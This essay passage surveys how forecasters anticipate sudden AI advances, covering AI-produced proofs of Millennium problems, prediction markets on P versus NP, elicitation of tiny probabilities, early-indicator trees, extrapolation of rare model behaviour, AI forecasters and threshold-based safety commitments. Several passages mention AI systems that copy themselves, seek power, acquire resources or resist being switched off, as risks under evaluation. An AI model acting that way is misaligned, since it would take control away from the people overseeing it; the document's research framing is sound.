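From then on, the public knew that OpenAI was still training an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and had tried it on all the open Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The failure to solve the Riemann hypothesis was weak evidence that the problem was hard, because OpenAI had moved its agents to Navier–Stokes within days. In October, OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once, according to Williams.

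A forecaster who took all this seriously still couldn't have predicted the week. Suppose that in October someone gave a 30% chance that existing methods would produce a proof within a year, and otherwise expected to wait about a decade. The chance of a proof in any particular 40 days of that year would be about 4%. That is roughly four times the chance implied by a 2035 median and 80 times the chance Claude gave, but a proof in that window would still be unlikely.

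The final stage also took only 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November by Alpöge's timeline, which is about the length of the window in Claude's question. A monthly survey could have recorded one forecast before the work began and the next when it was nearly finished.

### What insiders knew

For four days in November, people at Anthropic could have put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of the year at nearly 100%, while the forecast date on Metaculus was still around 2035.

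Earlier in the process, inside information was of limited value. OpenAI's staff knew how capable their new model was and had better access to it than anyone. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying of the Millennium problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." That could mean a 1% chance or a 40% chance. The company says it began the effort partly to test the model, so trying may have seemed worthwhile even if success was unlikely.

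Its staff changed their minds quickly once they had results. They had also given the agents some supposedly easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of them, a version of the Navier–Stokes question for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Surprised, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem and moved the other agents to it. They had the proof a few days later. For most of 2026, the people with the best information would probably not have forecast much better than the public, and their advantage became large only in the last few days.

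The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was wrong. It was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who at that point had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, but not Navier–Stokes itself. A forecaster who raised their estimate after hearing on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved would have relied on a false report, although the higher estimate would have proved right within a week. Such rumours are weak evidence about a particular proof, but better evidence that serious people think one is within reach.

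Months before Alpöge's announcement, there was another signal that few outsiders could see. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had shared a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than 900 pages long, with other mathematicians. Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems.

Forecasters may find it harder to learn about unfinished mathematical work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's coding agent in their research, and Buckmaster said he had asked whether the company had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the issue is whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools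 for unpublished discoveries. Mathematicians who decide the tools aren't safe have a reason to keep quiet about unfinished work, and forecasters would then hear fewer rumours, true or false.

### The market on P versus NP

After the Riemann proof, attention turned to P versus NP, the Millennium problem that asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and software quoted by Mowshowitz, noted that real-money markets put the chance of an answer before 2028 at over 50%, up from 5% a week earlier.

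Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, although he also thought 5% had been too low, which is unusual because long shots tend to be overpriced. He had no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. He objected more clearly to the 16% price for a verified answer by the end of 2026, then 37 days away, which he considered too high. He thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

The two prices are hard to reconcile. If the daily chance of an answer is constant, an even chance before 2028 implies about a 6% chance in the first 37 days, while a 16% chance in those 37 days implies about 85% before 2028. The prices are consistent only if the chance was unusually high during the 37 days, perhaps because traders suspected that somebody already had a proof. McKenzie said he hadn't traded, partly because he did not think he had a better "whisper network" than the people who were buying.

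Moving from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. That is justified if the Riemann proof was 19 times as likely if P versus NP was going to be settled before 2028 as if it wasn't. A ratio that large isn't absurd, because forecasters had given the proof about a 1% chance, and if AI were about to settle P versus NP, it might well prove the Riemann hypothesis first.

But the two solved problems may be poor guides to P versus NP. Stepanov's argument had already settled a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in September that breakthroughs in nearby research had been raising hopes for Navier–Stokes for some years. P versus NP has no comparable history of near misses, and computer scientists have proved that several broad families of known techniques can't settle it. AI might find a new technique, but a forecaster has much less reason to expect one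 within 13 months, so a price well below 50% seems easier to defend.

Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) reported panic on social media that AI would solve P versus NP and break the encryption that protects banks. Most computer scientists expect P and NP to be different, and a proof of that would not threaten encryption. Encryption would be in danger only if the two turned out to be the same and the proof led to a fast, practical method for breaking it. The market pays out on either answer, so even an accurate price of 50% would not have meant that bank accounts had a 50% chance of becoming insecure.

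## Ways to anticipate AI jumps better, and how far they can be trusted

Claude gave the Riemann proof a 0.05% chance of arriving within 40 days, while the Metaculus crowd's median date implied about 0.9%. Most people would call both "very unlikely". Researchers have tried to improve forecasts like these by changing how they ask for small probabilities, how they reward forecasters, and which questions they choose. Others extrapolate from tests of AI models or have AI make the forecasts.

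### Asking for very small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. It then showed the same people a list of known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 30 million. In a world of 8 billion people, the first answer implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270.

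Neither answer is very trustworthy. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in which the institute removed the smallest probabilities from the list. Several people then chose the lowest number that remained, so they may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. People seem to give higher numbers when asked for percentages. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

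Comparisons can help when people know something about both risks. During the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common and raised her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the true figure was about 1 in 50,000. No similar reasoning connects lightning to AI, so comparing the two mainly helps people grasp what small numbers look like.

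Researchers can also use questions with known answers to test which format works best. Karger said early results from a few hundred people suggested that people gave more accurate small probabilities in some formats than in others, but he did not know whether the finding would hold up.

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people often treat a tiny probability as zero but exaggerate it once asked to think about it, so no single correction will work for everyone. The institute planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves, and to test them in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities.

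Commenters on the post suggested easier improvements. Forecasters could first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then narrow it down. Organisers could also point out what people's answers imply. For example, someone who gives a 1% risk of extinction from biology and 0.8% from natural pandemics is implying that nature accounts for most of that risk, which they may not believe. Another commenter noted that the 2022 tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, a loss of 99.99994% of humanity. Many forecasters were probably imagining a smaller loss, and changing the answer format would not correct that misunderstanding.

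### Predicting other people's answers

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting another group's median answer. If forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully, their best strategy is to do the same.

But the method also rewards people for ignoring evidence they think others lack. Suppose everyone has read a report that puts a risk at 2%. One forecaster's own research points to 10%, and she trusts the two sources equally, so her honest estimate is 6%. Her best guess is that the other group's research also points to 6%. If they average that with the report's 2%, they will say 4%, so she should say 4% as well. But if they reason as she does, they will say about 3%, and if everyone keeps reasoning this way, they will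 all end up repeating the report's 2%.

Few people reason that many steps ahead, and someone who stops at 4% still uses some of her own research. But the incentive is weakest for forecasters who know something new. In July 2022, a participant who had heard about Google's Minerva model would have lost points for an accurate forecast if the other group had not heard of it.

Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* shows how this affects policy analysis. Clancy needed a probability of biological catastrophe to estimate whether faster science is worth its dangers, and he preferred the superforecasters' lower figures to the experts'. He did so partly because people who predicted others' views well gave lower estimates, and partly because there was some evidence of a pessimistic bias among those who gave high ones.

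He also cited a study of development programmes, in which superforecasters' and academics' best guesses were equally accurate but superforecasters gave better ranges. Clancy called this evidence scant, and the near-tie between the two groups on the 2022 tournament's early questions has not made it much stronger.

### Choosing early indicators

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that would change people's long-run forecasts. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, named events that would change that probability, and estimated by how much. These answers form a conditional tree, a diagram whose branches show how the forecast would change depending on whether each event happens.

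A good indicator must have a reasonable chance of happening and must matter if it does. The researchers combine the two by asking how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. This is the same as the improvement they expect in their log score. Someone who believes a probability *p* expects a log score of

*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example in its summary of a related project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A worried forecaster sees a 25% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. There is a 20% chance of a reassuring development by 2030, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%. Without it, the estimate would rise to 29.7%.

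| What the forecaster knows | Expected log score |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | −0.562 |
| Whether the reassuring development happened | −0.533 |
| Whether the catastrophe will happen | 0 |

The indicator is worth 0.029 out of a possible 0.562, or about 5% of what the forecaster would learn from a perfect oracle. That is more than almost every question in the case study is worth.

McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then rated a shorter list more carefully. The researchers compared the results with popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows each question's value as a share of the maximum.

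| Question | Origin | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel or the internet | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Best question from the platforms | Platforms | 0.28% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms, a statistically significant difference. The platforms' questions focused more on how fast AI would advance and less on the harm it might do.

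With only eight raters, one person can change the ranking. The question about banking and voting did well partly because one person rated it very highly, and every question had at least one rater who expected to learn little or nothing from it. The first round of filtering also worked badly. As a check, the researchers had included one question chosen at random from the bottom half of the list, and the experts ranked it second among those resolving by 2030. The ratings also depend on the raters' predictions of how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until 2030.

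The method has a more basic limitation for anticipating jumps. Interviewers looked for events that the forecaster considered at least 10% likely, and the scoring gives little weight to anything rarer. In the related project, sceptics saw about a 1% chance that evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Such a finding would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The formula above gives the question only about 2% of the maximum score because the sceptics expected the answer to be no, so it ranks as a poor use of forecasters' time even though a yes would be an excellent warning sign.

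Early indicators may not settle the main disagreement either. The related project brought together 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts for eight weeks. The median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried expert's fell from 25% to 20%. One of the best indicators they found would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2.

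Yet both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would be better than people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Events before 2030 can't do much to resolve that disagreement.

### Extrapolating rare behaviour in AI models

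Evaluators have an advantage over people who study wars or pandemics because they can run a model as many times as their budget allows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses this advantage. A company might test a model on a few thousand requests before release and then receive billions, so a harmful answer that never appeared in testing could appear every day.

Counting harmful answers doesn't help when a test produces none, so the researchers estimated the probability that each request would produce the harmful answer, even if that probability was tiny, and studied the highest values. According to extreme value theory, the highest values in a large sample often follow a regular pattern whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. If the chance for the riskiest request is 1 in 10ᵏ, the method relies on *k* shrinking by the same proportion each time the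 number of requests grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, so *k* is 6. The forecast for larger numbers depends on how fast *k* shrinks:

| Requests | *k* falls by 20% | *k* falls by 25% | *k* falls by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
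| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 340 | 1 in 110 |

A model that looked safe in testing could therefore be quite likely to misbehave on its worst request after release. Small errors in the slope also grow quickly, producing a tenfold range by the last row of this example. Jones and colleagues found that they could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including helping with dangerous chemistry and trying to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

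The method assumes that the model stays the same and that later requests resemble the test requests. If users discover a new way around the safeguards, or the company gives the model new tools, the old pattern no longer applies. The method can forecast surprises that come from using the same model a thousand times more, but not those that come from building a better one.

### AI as a forecaster

AI models have recently become good forecasters on ordinary questions. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points. On questions from May to August 2026, they led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

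Two teams could tie on average and still differ greatly in how well they forecast rare events. A Metaculus point is a hundredth of a unit of log score. If a fifth of the questions concerned events with a true chance of 1%, and one team always said 0.1%, that tenfold error would lower its average score by about 0.28 points per question. That is as large as the actual gap between the teams, which was not statistically significant.

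The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger comparison, ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026 the institute said that AI models had probably become as accurate as superforecasters.

If so, forecasters had underestimated AI again. In a LEAP survey published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that some superforecasters thought an early win would mean little. The human scores came from a single round of forecasts in 2024, many questions favoured systems with quick access to data, and developers could keep entering new models until one did well. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the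 result, but the objections are reasonable.

The most detailed analysis is *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). Entrants see a recent market price for each market question, so a bot can do fairly well by repeating it. On the benchmark's scale, perfect forecasts score 100, always answering 50% scores 50, and copying the market price scores 70.9.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Best AI entry, Cassi | 76.6 |
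| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close. A forecaster can match superforecasters without beating the market, since these are different benchmarks.

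The models' weak scores without a market price are worrying for anyone who wants warning of an AI breakthrough, because the most important questions may have no well-informed market to copy. The tested models lacked the tools that outside entries use, though, so the best systems would probably do better. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times experiment in which an AI matched the market on US interest rates but relied heavily on market prices.

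ForecastBench contains many unlikely events. About half its market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. But the most active AI entries had answered only about 3,000 market questions, so perhaps 1,500 had prices in that range. That is fewer than the 1,900 needed for an even chance of using the Brier score to distinguish a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 0.1%. The superforecasters had 57 market questions with known answers.

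Tests on past events could supply many more questions, but they can overstate how well language models forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) disputes earlier claims that these models rival human forecasters. A model may have read about the outcome during training, or a search tool may find an article written after the event. Such leaks are especially damaging in tests on rare events, because knowing about one famous surprise could affect a model's score more than hundreds of ordinary forecasts.

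AI's main advantage may be that it can forecast cheaply and often. A company could have a model update its forecasts on thousands of broad questions every morning, including questions that nobody would pay a panel to consider. Fewer events would then be missed because nobody had asked about them, and within a few years enough questions would be resolved to test whether the model's small probabilities are accurate.

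### Whether policy should use these probabilities

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a post that accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew more than 110 million views. Millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely put the probability of human extinction at 10%, 20% or more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

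In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued against using such numbers. They considered three ways to justify a probability. A base rate requires similar past events, and none is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. A prediction from theory, like the physics used to predict an asteroid's path, requires a theory that doesn't exist for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' success on ordinary questions is poor evidence that they can judge the risk of extinction. They also argued that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on guesses that reasonable people can reject.

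The usual reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to write them down. Karger makes this point in the interview, saying that debates about AI policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter, without anyone saying how large. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. It is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above

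$10 billion / (0.1 × $10 trillion) = 1%.

A government that rejects the measure because of its cost is acting as if the chance were lower.

Both sides have a point, and which point matters more depends on the price of the measure. At $10 billion, the worried experts' 20% would justify it and the sceptics' 0.12% would not, so the policy depends on a probability that nobody can check. At $100 million, the required probability falls to 0.01%, and both groups should support the measure. One participant from the sceptical group said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same response. Only the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million would be too low to justify the cheaper measure, and the same people had said 2% when asked in a different way.

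Even good probabilities may not influence decisions. US intelligence agencies tried crowd forecasting after the tournaments of 2011 to 2015, but it never became part of their regular reporting. Karger says that analysts had little incentive to take part, since others would remember only their bad forecasts, and that officials wanted explanations as well as numbers. Taleb and colleagues say that in their experience most decision-makers are poorly equipped to use probabilities. Morris suggests asking how likely a disaster is under each of several policies, because the policy is what officials can choose.

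In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan developed their alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think its effects will depend largely on how quickly people and organisations adapt, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

Resilience is attractive to anyone who doubts these forecasts. A hospital that can run without its computers is better prepared for an AI-assisted cyberattack, an ordinary one or a power cut, whichever comes first. It still has to decide how much to spend, but it can justify much of the cost with familiar risks that have base rates. The argument is weaker for dangers that no ordinary preparation covers, such as an AI system that people can't switch off.

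### Commitments triggered by measurements

A company or government can also decide in advance what it will do if AI reaches a particular level. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help people with basic training create a biological weapon, it will not release the model until certain safeguards are in place. OpenAI's risk ratings, which forecasters tried to predict in 2025, serve a similar purpose. Someone who expects the threshold to be crossed next year and someone who expects it in 2050 can sign the same commitment, and the second person should expect it to require almost nothing of them for decades.

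The plan works only if somebody notices in time that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose a company tests its models every three months, needs two weeks to measure the results, and takes four months to build safeguards. In the worst case, a model crosses the threshold just after a test, and the safeguards are ready seven and a half months later. If the ability doubles every 3.6 months, as time horizons recently have, it will have grown 4.2-fold by then. The company must therefore set the threshold at less than a quarter of the level it considers dangerous. To do this, it needs to forecast how fast the ability will grow, though not a date, and forecasters have recently made large errors about the speed of growth.

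Testing more often helps only if progress is gradual. A single new model that is five times as capable as the last would pass both the trigger and the danger level at once. In that case the company must finish its tests and safeguards before anyone uses the model, including its own staff.

The measurement can also be wrong or late. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% or 100% on the same puzzles depending on the setup, so it would have crossed an 80% threshold in one setup but not the other. METR's time horizons sometimes lag behind new models and are least reliable for the longest tasks, where the most consequential thresholds may lie. A company can change its own rules, as OpenAI did when it dropped its persuasion rating. An outside body that runs the tests and has access to unreleased models would reduce that risk, provided the company can't choose when the tests happen.
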